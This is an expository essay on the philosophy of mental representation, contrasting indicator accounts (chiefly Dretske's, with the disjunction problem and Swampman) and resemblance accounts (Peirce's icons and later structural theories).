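# Indicators and icons: two accounts of how internal states represent

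## The question and its vocabulary

A driver checks the fuel gauge to find out how far the car can still go, and a road map to find out where to turn. The needle is useful because its position depends on the fuel. As the tank empties, a float sinks and the needle sinks with it, though nothing about the needle resembles petrol. The map is useful because its lines cross and branch in the same pattern as the roads, so a driver can learn from the map alone that two villages have no direct road between them.

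Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists ask whether states inside a brain or a computer stand for things in either of two ways. They call such states mental representations. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes these as parts of a cognitive system, whether human, animal or artificial, that stand for or are about other things, often outside that system. On one account, an inner state represents roughly as an instrument's needle does. It carries information about some condition and has acquired the job of doing so within a larger system (a *function to indicate*). On the rival account, it represents roughly as a map does. It belongs to a structure that shares a pattern of relations with the thing it stands for (a homomorphism, in mathematical terms), and the system uses that structure as a model.

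Cognitive science explains how an animal finds its way home, or how a person recognises a face, by citing what their internal states represent. If those states represent nothing, the explanations need replacing. For an artificial system, the question bears on whether its states are about anything in their own right or mean something only to the engineers who read them.

### Vehicle, content and target

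Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* defines a *vehicle* as the physical state or structure that bears content. In the car, the vehicle is the position of the needle. In a brain, it might be a single neuron or the activity of a population of neurons. Researchers often use the word to refer to such a state without yet deciding what it represents, or whether it represents anything. Whatever a representation causes, it causes through its vehicle. In Egan's example of an adding device, two physical states cause a third, and under a suitable interpretation the three stand for 2, 3 and 5. The numbers themselves play no causal role.

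The *content* of a representation is what it represents or, more exactly, in Egan's account, how things must be for the representation to be accurate. A fuel gauge needle at the halfway mark has the content that the tank is half full. Content can be fine or coarse. In an example from James Liszka, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, someone checks a half-full petrol tank first with a gauge and then by striking its side. The gauge reading and the sound both depend on the fuel level, but the sound shows only that the tank is not full.

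The *target* of a representation is the thing that a person or system uses it to deal with on a given occasion. Suppose a walker mistakenly tries to find her way through one valley with a map of the next. The map's content is the next valley, but its target is the valley she is standing in. Although the map is accurate, she gets lost because its content does not fit its target.

A fuel gauge has its content only because a manufacturer chose the scale and drivers know how to read it. Philosophers call such content *derived* because it depends on interpreters outside the system. A state has *original* content if it has that content without any such interpreter. A plausible example is a scrub jay's memory of where it buried food. The bird goes back and digs in that spot whether or not any biologist credits it with a memory. A forester can count a tree's rings to learn its age, but, as Martínez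 points out, nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. He applies the same distinction to neuroscience. If researchers get to decide the conditions under which activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex, represents colour, the result is a theory of what V4 represents for researchers. Many philosophers want a theory of what it represents for the animal. Egan thinks they are unlikely to get one. In her view, the causal and structural facts limit which contents a theorist may assign to a state, and the theorist's explanatory purposes determine the choice among them.

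*Misrepresentation* occurs when a state represents things as other than they are. On a dark night, a large rat may cause the inner state that a person normally goes into on seeing a cat, and the person then represents the rat as a cat. Philosophers on all sides require a theory of representation to allow for this, which is harder than it looks. Martínez shows why with a toy theory that, he says, nobody has ever held: a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall causes a certain visual state, and a white wall under a hidden red bulb causes the same state. According to the toy theory, the state means "red wall, or white wall in red light", which is true in both cases. The theory therefore can't count the state as mistaken about the white wall, or about anything else, because anything that causes the state becomes part of what it means.

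When the fuel gauge's float jams, the needle may rest at the halfway mark even though the tank is empty. This is an error only if the halfway position means "half full" rather than "half full, or the float has jammed". So a theory has to fix content determinately before it can allow for mistakes, and Egan argues that a theory meets both requirements or neither. She discusses the state in a frog's brain that triggers the flick of its tongue. Theorists have variously proposed that this state represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. A frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has misrepresented the speck if the state represents flies, but has made no mistake if it represents small dark moving things.

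### Icons, indices and symbols

The American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) supplied the classical terms for the difference between the gauge and the map. In his 1894 essay *What Is a Sign?*, he divided signs into three kinds according to what connects them with their objects. *Icons*, or likenesses, convey ideas of things by imitating them. *Indices*, or indications, show something about things because they are physically connected to them, as a weathercock is to the wind. *Symbols*, such as most words, get their meanings through usage.

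A passage in the posthumous *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994) gives a sharper test, which is whether a sign would keep the feature that makes it significant if its object or its interpreter were removed. A pencil streak can serve as an icon of a geometrical line even if no such line exists, because the streak has its shape regardless. A bullet hole is an index of a shot. There would be no hole without the shot, but the hole is there whether or not anybody connects it with a gun. A spoken word would signify nothing without people who understand it in a certain way. Legg (2008), in *The Problem of the Essential Icon*, restates the division by counting the things that each kind of signifying involves. A cloud shaped like Richard Nixon would have that shape even if Nixon had never lived, so the likeness depends on the cloud's own features. A footprint involves both the print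 and a foot. An amber traffic light involves the lamp, the thing it signifies, and a convention connecting them that drivers have to learn.

For Peirce, likeness did not have to be visual. He called an icon a *diagram* if the relations among its parts are analogous to the relations among the parts of its object, and he noted that many diagrams look nothing like what they represent. Legg's example is the London Underground map. Its designers straightened the lines and evened out the distances, and passengers find it more useful as a result, because they need to know the order of the stations and where lines meet. Peirce also thought icons were distinctive because a person can examine one and discover truths about the object beyond those that went into making it. For example, if a surveyor plots towns one at a time from bearings, anyone with the finished map can measure the distance between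 two towns that the surveyor never compared.

Few actual signs belong to one kind only. A footprint is an index because a foot made it and an icon because it has the foot's shape. Peirce classed photographs, despite their close likeness to their objects, as indices in one respect, because the way they were made physically forced them to match the scene point by point. He also wrote in the *Collected Papers* that an index must share some quality with its object, because the object has really affected it, and that it therefore involves "a sort of Icon". His example of a yardstick shows how he decided such cases. He called it an index, although it has the length of a yard and might pass for an icon of one, because its value comes from a physical connection. People can trust it beyond what the eye can judge only because someone has compared it mechanically, directly or through other measures,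 with the standard bar in London.

Maps also depend on indices. Peirce observed that a drawing of a wheel leaves the viewer uncertain whether it copies a real wheel or an imaginary one, and that a map with no known landmark, scale or compass points shows where a place is no better than the map of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels* does. In terms of vehicle, content and target, a map gets much of its content from the layout it shares with the place, while the landmark and compass points help the user apply it to the right target.

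### The interpretant and the inner reader

Peirce held that a sign must not only be connected to its object but also produce an *interpretant*, an effect on whoever interprets it. When a gardener sees a molehill and thinks of a mole, the molehill is the sign, the mole is the object, and the gardener's thought is the interpretant. That thought is itself about the mole, so it is another sign of the same object and must have its own interpretant, perhaps the further thought that the mole will ruin the lawn. The further thought must have an interpretant too. One of Peirce's definitions includes this consequence, with each interpretant becoming a sign in turn "and so on *ad infinitum*". He added that if the series stops, the sign is at the least imperfect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of his early reasoning, a last sign would have no interpretant and so would not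 be a sign. The sign before it would then lack a proper interpretant and not be a sign either, and the same would follow for every earlier sign in the chain.

This did not worry Peirce, who in the 1860s was arguing that every thought develops out of earlier thoughts. Late in life he came to see chains of signs as tending towards an ideal end, where inquiry is complete and no further interpretation is needed. Scholars still disagree about whether he abandoned the idea that the chain is endless.

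An endless series of thoughts may be tolerable in a community of inquirers, but it is much more awkward as an explanation of how signs work inside a single head. Suppose that a pattern of activity in someone's visual cortex is a sign of a cat. The person cannot be its interpreter, because she does not observe her own cortex. If some inner reader takes the pattern to stand for a cat, that reader must already represent cats in order to understand it, so it needs inner signs of its own and another reader for those. Philosophers call this imagined reader a *homunculus*, or little man. The explanation would require infinitely many of them, and at every stage it would leave unexplained the ability to understand a sign, which is what the theory was meant to explain. A pattern of voltages in a computer raises the same difficulty. An engineer can interpret the pattern, but its content is then derived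 from the engineer's interpretation.

The regress is most serious for symbols. A word has its meaning by a rule, and following the rule requires grasping it, which again takes inner representation. O'Brien, a philosopher of mind, reports that his colleagues widely accept a related objection, that explaining mental representation by convention breaks the *naturalism constraint*, the demand that a theory explain meaning without presupposing meanings. Of the three connections in Peirce's division, this leaves causation, which indices rely on, and resemblance, which icons rely on.

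Peirce's example of the bullet hole does not stop the regress. The hole keeps its connection with the shot even when nobody notices it, but Peirce also wrote that nothing is a sign unless someone interprets it as one. The two remarks are compatible if a thing can be fit to serve as a sign before it actually serves as one, a distinction Peirce himself drew. But the states in a head are supposed to be actually serving as signs, so by his account they still need an interpreter.

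Many later philosophers therefore replace the interpreter with something simpler. In the scheme Martínez describes, a *producer* creates a representation and a *consumer* uses it. In a car, for example, a switch might open a reserve tank whenever the needle of the fuel gauge drops below a certain mark. The switch uses the needle's position without understanding anything about petrol, so it needs no inner signs and the regress does not start. Whether the needle represents the fuel *to the switch* or is simply one link in a causal chain is a separate question from what the needle's position would mean.

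### What a state represents, and whether it represents at all

There are two questions about how internal states represent. The first is what determines a state's content. To use Martínez's example, why does activity in an animal's place cells, neurons that fire when it is at a particular spot, represent places rather than days of the week? The second is what makes a state a representation at all, when so much else in the same brain, such as the colour of the neurons or the state of a single ion channel, is not one. In *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, Ramsey (2016) argues that philosophers and cognitive scientists have tended either to treat these as one question or to neglect the question of what a state does when it functions as a representation. He has challenged theorists to answer that neglected question, and calls this the job description challenge.

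Either question can be answered without answering the other. We can say that a tree's rings would signify years of growth, even though they don't function as representations for the tree. Conversely, an investigator who takes apart an unfamiliar machine might work out that it uses a stored layout to steer without knowing which terrain the layout depicts.

Theorists disagree widely about where representation begins. Nearly everyone denies that river pebbles represent anything, and many accept that some activity in the brain's visual pathways does. Cognitive scientists are divided on cases in between, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signals bacteria use to register how many of their own kind are nearby. Even a skilled performance may involve less representation than an observer would guess. A fielder could catch a ball by computing where it will land, which would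 require inner states that stand for the ball's position and acceleration. The fielder could instead run so that the ball appears to move at a constant speed, and reach the right place without representing the landing point.

Theorists disagree about how far one question can be answered without the other. Martínez reports that many treat the two as relatively independent, while some, including the philosopher Nicholas Shea, think they have to be tackled together. Ramsey thinks that when the questions are kept apart, some accounts that philosophers have treated as rivals turn out to be complementary, because one explains the functional role of representing and the other explains the content that goes with it.

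## Dretske on how an indicator comes to represent, 1981–1995

Fred Dretske (1932–2013), an American philosopher, developed the best-known version of the view that inner states represent as gauges do. He started from *information*, which he thought existed before there were minds to interpret it. Tracks in snow carry information about the animals that made them even if no hunter ever sees them, so a theory that explains minds through information does not need an interpreter inside the head. Dretske presented the idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) and kept revising it until the mid-1990s, largely to explain how thoughts can be false when information, as he defined it, cannot.

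### Information and certainty

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restated the definition at the centre of the book. A signal carries the information that a condition T holds only if, given the signal, the probability of T is 1. Without the signal, the probability of T must be less than 1, since otherwise the signal would add nothing. If V is the vehicle, the two requirements are:

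P(T | V) = 1, and P(T) < 1

where P(T | V) is the probability of T given V. A fuel gauge needle at the halfway mark carries the information that the tank is half full only if, with the needle there, the tank is certain to be half full.

The full definition also has a term, *k*, for what the receiver already knows. Suppose a coin lies under one of three cups, and Ann has seen that the left cup is empty. If someone lifts the middle cup and it is empty too, Ann gets the information that the coin is under the right one. Bob, who didn't see under the left cup, learns only that the coin is not under the middle one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that Dretske's later theory leaves *k* out, at least for the simplest representations. Knowledge has content, so a theory that explains content can't assume knowledge.

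Dretske had three reasons for holding that a signal carries the information that something is so only if it makes it certain. First, with a lower threshold, such as a probability of 0.9, a signal could carry two pieces of information separately but not together. It could make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a fox and 0.91 probable that it is lame, while the probability of a lame fox was only 0.82. Second, he wanted information to survive copying, a requirement he called the *xerox principle*. If the sound in a visitor's ears carries the information that a bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound should carry the information about the button too. With two links of 0.91 each, the probability at the end of the chain might be only about 0.83, so the information would be lost even though each link met the 0.9 threshold. Third,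 he tied information to knowledge. A person who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that she has the information that it is.

One objection is that nothing is ever certain, since a spring in the gauge might weaken or someone might have bent the needle. Dretske replied by comparing information with emptiness. We call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air, because we don't count air as one of the things it might contain. Similarly, when we work out what information a needle's position carries, we hold fixed the stiffness of the spring and the soundness of the wiring. He called such background facts *channel conditions*, and the probability of 1 is relative to them. He admitted that deciding what counts as fixed is partly pragmatic.

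The connection between V and T must not be a coincidence. A thermometer in one room carries no information about a second room that happens to be equally warm, because it would have given the same reading if the second room had been cold. But the connection can be purely local. Dretske illustrated this with a doorbell in his later work, where he usually wrote of *indication* instead of information. In a neighbourhood where only people press doorbells, the ringing indicates that someone is at the door. If squirrels began pressing them too, it would no longer indicate that.

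### Why an indicator cannot be wrong

By this definition, no signal can carry the information that T when T is false. Dretske accepted this, remarking that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But if an inner state represented whatever it carried information about, it could never occur unless its content were true, and nobody could mistake a rat for a cat. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, cites Dretske's view that only a system that can get things wrong has anything like meaning when it gets them right.

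In an example with invented figures, a cell in a frog's visual system fires when something small and dark crosses the frog's view. An experimenter sometimes flicks pellets past the frog. Flies cause 70 per cent of the firings and pellets cause the other 30 per cent. A fly is in view 5 per cent of the time and a pellet 2 per cent, and the two never appear together.

| Condition | Probability at any moment | Probability when the cell fires |
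|---|---|---|
| A fly is in view | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| A pellet is in view | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| A fly or a pellet is in view | 0.07 | 1 |

Given that the cell fires, only "a fly or a pellet is in view" has a probability of 1, so the cell carries that information and not the information that a fly is in view. When a pellet sets the cell off, the frog makes no mistake, because a fly or a pellet is in view. If windblown dirt also began to set the cell off, the cell would carry the information that a fly, a pellet or dirt is in view, and the frog would still be right.

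The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew attention to this difficulty in 1984. It is called the *disjunction problem* because the theory gives a state a content joined by "or" where we expect a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* considers whether normal conditions might remove the unwanted causes. In good light and at close range, people don't mistake foxes for dogs, so perhaps only what causes a state in good conditions belongs to its content. This deals with some cases, but it does not exclude the pattern of light that a dog casts on the retina, which is a link in the causal chain from the dog to the inner state even when viewing conditions are perfect.

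One could also ask for less than certainty. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, gives a weaker test, by which V indicates T if V makes T more probable than it would otherwise be:

P(T | V) > P(T)

T must also be part of some wider condition that does have probability 1 given V, as "a fly" is part of "a fly or a pellet". Facchin credits this revision to Dretske's work from 1988 onwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories says that Dretske only hints at a looser notion, and that he argued against one in his 1981 book. The weaker test allows the cell to indicate flies, but it also allows the cell to indicate pellets, whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.3. We can't settle the matter by choosing the condition whose probability rises most, because the answer depends on how we measure the rise. The rise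 is larger for flies if we subtract the earlier probability from the later one (0.65 against 0.28), but larger for pellets if we divide the later by the earlier (15 times against 14). Something about the frog other than these probabilities must therefore make the cell a fly detector.

### What an indicator is for

Dretske held that a state represents what it has the job of indicating. In his 1981 book he explained the idea with a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place, even if the mapmaker made a mistake and there is none, because blue ink on maps has the job of carrying that information. The meaning belongs to the type of mark, so an instance that fails to do the job still has that meaning.

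Dretske thought that concepts acquire their functions through learning. An adult shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects her until some state in her head responds consistently to birds. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she has a false belief, because the aeroplane has set off a state that developed to carry the information that something is a bird. Dretske saw that this training might not settle what a concept means. Every sample of water that a child learns from also contains oxygen atoms, so her concept might mean oxygen instead of water. He replied that the meaning depends on which features of the samples she has become sensitive to. She does not call rust or air "water", though both contain oxygen, so oxygen is not the feature she is responding to.

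In a 1986 paper, Dretske introduced the term *functional meaning*. Feser (2010) explains it with a faulty doorbell. Even when a fault makes the bell ring, we count the ringing as meaning that someone has pushed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. But people gave the bell that function, so its meaning is derived. Dretske needed functions that nobody had assigned, and he looked for them in biology.

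Dretske seems to have shared a common view of biological functions, that a part's function is whatever past selection favoured it, or parts of its kind, for doing. On this view, a pineal gland has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even if disease has left it unable to secrete any. If a state can have the function of indicating flies in the same way, it keeps that function when it fails, and those failures are the errors that the 1981 definition did not allow for. Since the function depends on history, it is independent of anyone's opinion about what the state ought to do.

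### How a state gets its job

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske combined this account of content with an explanation of why a brain state's content should make any difference to what the animal does. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, illustrates the worry that it makes none with an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. Her words have meanings, but the meanings may have nothing to do with why the glass breaks. A brain state might likewise move muscles through its electrical and chemical properties alone, whatever its content.

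*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) begins its account of Dretske's answer with his premise that natural indicators are everywhere. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree's trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. If the tree stood in dry country, the ring may also indicate that more rain than usual fell that year. But the ring does not represent these facts, because it does not have the job of indicating them.

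A thermostat contains a strip of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends and its curvature indicates the temperature of the room. When the room cools to a set level, the strip closes a circuit and the furnace comes on. An engineer built the strip into the switch because its curvature indicates temperature, and so gave it the function of indicating temperature. For Dretske, the curvature represents the temperature because it has this function. An identical strip in a drawer indicates temperature just as well, but it represents nothing because it has not been given that function.

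In this sense, an indicator represents only through its place in a whole system. The strip correlates with the air temperature even in the drawer, but its function depends on a switch, a furnace and a reason for connecting the strip to them. Dretske made the reference to systems explicit in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). A system represents a property if it has the function of indicating that property in a certain range of objects, and it performs this function by going into different states for different values of the property. Part of the visual system, for example, might go into one state when there is a vertical line in a region of the visual field and into another when the line slopes. Facchin observes about a barometer that, strictly speaking, it is the instrument's being in a particular state that represents the pressure as having a particular value.

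To explain how content affects behaviour, Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. Lockery and Stich give the example of a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The rising temperature bent the strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and sent current to the door's motor. These events are the *triggering* causes of the movement. The *structuring* cause is the reason someone connected the thermostat to the door. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in hot weather. The structuring cause explains why warmth opens the door in this house when in another it would switch on the air conditioning. Dretske placed content among the structuring causes.

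The engineer and the owner have beliefs and purposes of their own, so neither thermostat can show where original content comes from. Learning might, because it connects one part of an animal to another without anybody having to understand what either part indicates. Suppose a rat is in a box with a light and a lever, and pressing the lever yields food only while the light is on. The rat already has an inner state, C, that occurs when the light is on, but C does not yet affect its paws. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. After enough repetitions, C causes the pressing movement, M. The rat's other inner states, some of which respond to noises or smells, do not come to cause M, because the food does not depend on anything they indicate. C came to cause M because it indicates the light. In Dretske's view, C thereby acquires the function of indicating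 the light and starts to represent it. He regarded C at this point as a belief, or at least a *proto-belief*.

A recording of a single trial would show the light, then C, then M. It would not show why C leads to M in this rat but not in its untrained twin. The explanation lies in the rat's training, and it has to mention that C indicates the light. So although C's electrical properties move the paw, C's connection with the light explains why they do.

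Rupert shows how the same process is supposed to deal with the disjunction problem. Suppose a farmer has an inner state that occurs when a cow is in front of him and sometimes, by mistake, when a horse is. By the strict definition, the state indicates only "a cow or a horse". But if it acquired its influence over fetching the milking stool through successes with cows, it has the function of indicating cows, and it represents cows even though horses still set it off. The same reasoning applies to the frog with the invented figures. If it learned to flick its tongue when the cell fires, and swallowing flies rewarded the flicking, then the firing represents a fly and the frog is wrong about the pellets. For a frog born with the connection, natural selection would have to supply the function. By 1988 Dretske accepted that unlearned states could have content, but he still thought that only content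 acquired by learning could explain what an animal does.

Dretske's appeal to function is in tension with the strict definition of indication and works much better with the weaker test, because selection can favour a part for doing something only if some parts of that kind actually do it. If indicating flies requires a probability of 1, then pellets must never set off the cell while the frog is learning, and Fodor doubted that real animals often learn in such conditions. Dretske might answer that the absence of pellets was a channel condition of the learning period, though it is hard to say which conditions count without bringing in the content that the theory is meant to explain. Rupert's farmer can learn without such conditions, but his state never carried the information that a cow was present. By the strict definition, it therefore acquired the function of indicating cows without ever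 having indicated them.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that no system has the function of maintaining a correlation. Her visual system can't have the function of ensuring that someone else's registers red only when something red is there. If the correlation holds across a population, it may be a by-product of each system performing its own function, as a thumping sound is a by-product of a heart's pumping. The objection seems less damaging to the rat case, where the relevant correlation is between the light and the states of one animal.

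Dretske described beliefs as maps "by means of which we steer", a phrase he took from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (not the William Ramsey of the job description challenge) and from David Armstrong. In his view, a belief is like a map because it carries information that the animal uses to guide its movements. A state that indicated the light but never affected what the rat did would not be a belief. William Ramsey later objected that a state which does affect the rat's behavior in this way is only a causal relay. Dretske's maps are not icons, since he did not require a belief to share any layout with what it is about. Even with a real map, he thought the blue ink got its meaning from the job mapmakers give it, not from the pattern it forms with the marks around it.

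Lockery and Stich asked whether nervous systems contain anything like this arrangement, and the best evidence they found came from *Aplysia*, a marine mollusc. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the animal draws in its gill. Different sensory neurons respond to touches on different parts of the siphon, and they connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. Experimenters paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail. Afterwards that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal, but an unpaired neuron did not. The experimenters traced the change to the junction between the sensory and motor neurons. Unlike the rat's food, the shock came whatever the animal did, but Lockery and Stich thought the difference unimportant, since in both cases what a neuron or state indicates determines whether it gains control. They also thought it unimportant that the training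 only strengthened an existing connection. An account in terms of recruitment needs a reason why this connection was strengthened rather than others, and the pairing with the shock provided one. Dretske's theory can in principle extend to machines, if training selects their internal states by similar means.

### The magnetic bacterium

Some marine bacteria have tiny internal magnets, called *magnetosomes*, that pull them towards magnetic north. Oxygen is dangerous to these bacteria, and in their home waters the pull also takes them down into sediment that contains little of it. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria can follow it upwards and die. Dretske introduced this example in 1986 while looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and then explained why it was not a clear case of a mistake.

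If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate where oxygen-free sediment is, the bacteria that follow the bar magnet have misrepresented their surroundings. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnetosomes have worked perfectly and the bacteria have been unlucky. The bacteria's evolutionary history supports both descriptions, because the magnetosomes helped earlier bacteria find safe sediment by lining up with the field.

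The same uncertainty affects human perception, where philosophers call it the problem of *distal* content. A woman who sees a chair across a room represents a solid object some distance away, not the light on her retinas. Otherwise she would not walk over and try to sit down. But her brain state indicates both the chair and the pattern of light, and it could not have been useful for finding chairs without responding to light. An account based on indication has to explain why the state represents the chair rather than the light.

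Adding more senses does not by itself make misrepresentation possible. If the bacteria could also detect dim light, the state that sends them downwards might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light", which would still be true beside the bar magnet. Dretske thought that animals capable of learning were different. A dog may first recognise its owner by smell, then by footsteps, and later by the sound of a particular car. If it can always learn another sign, its inner state has no fixed list of signs to represent, and the owner is the one thing that all the signs indicate.

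Barry Loewer replied in 1987 that learning stops when the animal dies, so the list is then complete and could be the content after all. Dretske could appeal to signs the dog might have learned if it had lived longer, but Loewer was not sure this would work. Slater argues more generally, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, that appealing to learning does not show that misrepresentation is possible. The proposal also seems to deny content to perceptual states that an animal has without learning, and Dretske gave it up as a general requirement in 1988. That left him without an explanation of how such states represent distant things.

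Papineau's rival theory, in *Teleosemantics*, handles this problem better. It derives a signal's content from the behaviour the signal leads to. When vervet monkeys hear the alarm call for leopards, they run into the trees, and the call is true when running into the trees helps them survive. Swimming along the magnetic field helps the bacteria survive if it leads to oxygen-free sediment, so their state is about the sediment, and the bar magnet makes it false. But accepting this would be a large concession for Dretske, whose account began with the information a state carries. In Papineau's account, a state's content depends on what would make the resulting behaviour succeed, and the reliable link with the magnetic field matters only as a means to that success.

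### Monarchs, viceroys and flashes of light

Lockery and Stich thought that recruitment was biologically realistic, but they denied that it gives states the precise contents that beliefs have. Their main example, which Dretske had used himself, involves monarch and viceroy butterflies. Monarchs store a foul-tasting substance from the plants they feed on, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. Viceroys look like monarchs but are harmless. In the example, a bird has learned from eating several foul-tasting monarchs, but has also eaten a viceroy or two and one monarch that lacked the poison. Some inner state now makes the bird avoid all of these butterflies. According to Lockery and Stich, recruitment does not determine whether that state represents foul-tasting monarchs, monarchs in general, or monarchs and viceroys.

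On Dretske's principle, the state represents the condition whose indication explains why the state came to cause the avoidance. The bird learned from eating foul-tasting monarchs, so Lockery and Stich take Dretske to be committed to saying that its state represents foul-tasting monarchs. They find the result implausible when they apply the same reasoning to the rat. If pressing the lever yields food on only some of the occasions when the light is on, the rat's state would represent only the flashes of light that come with food. They say that it surely represents the light, which is why the rat keeps pressing when no food comes. But if the state instead represents everything the animal cannot tell apart from the original cause, then the bird's state represents both monarchs and viceroys, and the bird can never be mistaken about either.

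In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) added a case in which the switch that turns on the rat's light also connects the lever to the food dispenser. The rat's state then indicates that the light is on, that a switch has closed, and that pressing the lever will produce food, and Stich could not tell which of these it had the function of indicating. He also argued that indication itself can be indeterminate. Imagine a species of bird that lives right across a state, with no viceroys at one end and gradually more toward the other, where there are many. The bird's internal state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys and monarchs or viceroys where viceroys are plentiful, but there is no principled point in between at which the change occurs.

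A defender of Dretske can answer some of these objections. The rat keeps pressing without food because every flash triggers C, and training has connected C to the lever. This triggering explanation holds whether C represents light or the chance of food. "Foul-tasting monarch" is also a sensible account of what the bird's internal state represents. The viceroy's disguise protects it because birds treat it as something nasty, and it is natural to say that the disguise fools them.

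Neither definition of "indicates", however, gives the expected answer in both examples. By the strict definition, the rat's state C indicates the light but not the food, since food comes only some of the time. C can therefore have been recruited only for indicating the light, which is the answer Lockery and Stich wanted. But by the same definition, the state of a bird that lives among viceroys indicates only "monarch or viceroy" and is never false, which is the wrong result. By the weaker test, the bird's state indicates foul-tasting monarchs, so a viceroy can deceive the bird, but the rat's state also indicates food, which leaves Stich's question about which function it has unanswered.

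Human beliefs are even more fine-grained. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry but did not believe that his mother would be, although Jocasta was his mother. Lockery and Stich concluded that Dretske's notion was useful for explaining animal behaviour but a poor model of human thought. Dretske, however, held that human beliefs differ from a rat's mainly in belonging to a much richer network. In an online discussion, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan went further than Lockery and Stich, saying that no theory based on information or biological function picks out contents as precise as those we take our thoughts to have. Rupert thinks a theory of content should help cognitive scientists explain intelligent behaviour, and need not reproduce every distinction people draw when they talk about beliefs.

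### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by coincidence, an exact physical duplicate of a living man, which he called *Swampman*. Suppose Swampman walks to the man's house and takes a beer from the fridge. His inner states respond to chairs, lights and beer bottles just as the man's do, but he has never learned anything and has no ancestors. The lightning made all the connections at once, so none of his states gained control of his movements because of what it indicates. On Dretske's account, his states have no functions and therefore no content, so he has no beliefs, including the belief that there is beer in the fridge.

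Many people find this incredible. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, which lists Dretske among the targets of the objection, adapts Shylock's speech in *The Merchant of Venice* to make the case: Swampman has eyes, hands and senses, and he laughs if we tickle him. Those who share the intuition conclude that any theory that denies he has thoughts is wrong.

Dretske accepted the consequence and defended it with his own example of a duplicate, a copy of a Toyota Tercel that comes into existence by chance. The copy has a needle where the fuel gauge would be, and the needle never moves. In a real Tercel the gauge would be broken, but nobody put the copy's needle there to do anything, so there is nothing that it fails to do. Dretske would say that if the needle can't be wrong about the fuel, it can't be right about it either. A needle that did follow the fuel would be useful to the first driver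 who found the car, but its content would then derive from the driver.

Defenders of such theories can also question how reliable the intuition is. People recognised water for thousands of years without knowing its chemical composition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories argues that people can likewise tell what others believe without being experts on what beliefs fundamentally are. Many philosophers who do not hold Dretske's theory also accept that two physically identical people can think about different things because their surroundings or pasts differ.

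Swampman might soon begin to represent things. In Rupert's statement of the theory, a state can acquire its function when success *maintains* an existing connection, as well as when success creates one. If reaching for bottles keeps bringing Swampman beer, and this keeps the relevant connections in place, his states will begin to represent bottles. His first trip to the fridge is harder for the theory to explain. It has the same triggering causes as a trip by the original man, and a psychologist who had not heard about the lightning would explain both trips in the same way and predict both equally well. Dretske has to say that the psychologist's explanation is false of Swampman. He intended content to explain why a person has the connections that produce such a trip, and Swampman has them because of the lightning.

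## The return of resemblance as shared structure, 1989–2004

On Dretske's account, the content of a state depends on its history, but a map can match a place whatever the map's history. If the lightning that made Swampman had also scorched lines into a plank, and by luck they matched the paths through the swamp, the match would be as good as a surveyor's map could provide. Between 1989 and 2004, several philosophers tried to explain content in terms of such matches. They were reviving the very old theory that the mind represents things by resembling them, though many of their colleagues thought it hopeless. Their main change was to replace likeness in appearance with likeness in structure.

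### Why resemblance lost favour

Robert Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, explains why likeness once seemed the obvious basis for thought. A cat cannot itself be in the mind, so thinking about cats requires something there to stand in for them, and it is hard to see how an idea could help anyone know about cats unless it resembled one. Medieval followers of Aristotle held that when a person perceives a red ball, the mind takes on the same forms, redness and roundness, that make the ball red and round. Berkeley and Hume spoke of images instead of forms, and philosophers described these images, a little uneasily, as red and round too. A round image took up only mental space, so it needed no room in the skull.

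The idea that mental states represent things by sharing properties such as color and shape stopped being credible once philosophers identified mental states with brain states. No part of the visual cortex turns red and round when someone looks at a red ball. Cummins held that neither neural states nor symbols can represent things by resembling them in this way. The numeral "7", for example, does not resemble the number seven, and it is not clear what would.

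In the late 1960s Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, made famous a logical objection to explaining representation as resemblance, and it applies to pictures as much as to brains. Resemblance is *reflexive*, because everything resembles itself, and *symmetric*, because if A resembles B, then B resembles A. Representation is neither. The Duke of Wellington resembles his portrait just as it resembles him, but he does not represent it, and the portrait does not represent itself. Resemblance is also too common to be enough for representation. Two cars from the same production line are more alike than a painting and its sitter, yet neither car represents the other.

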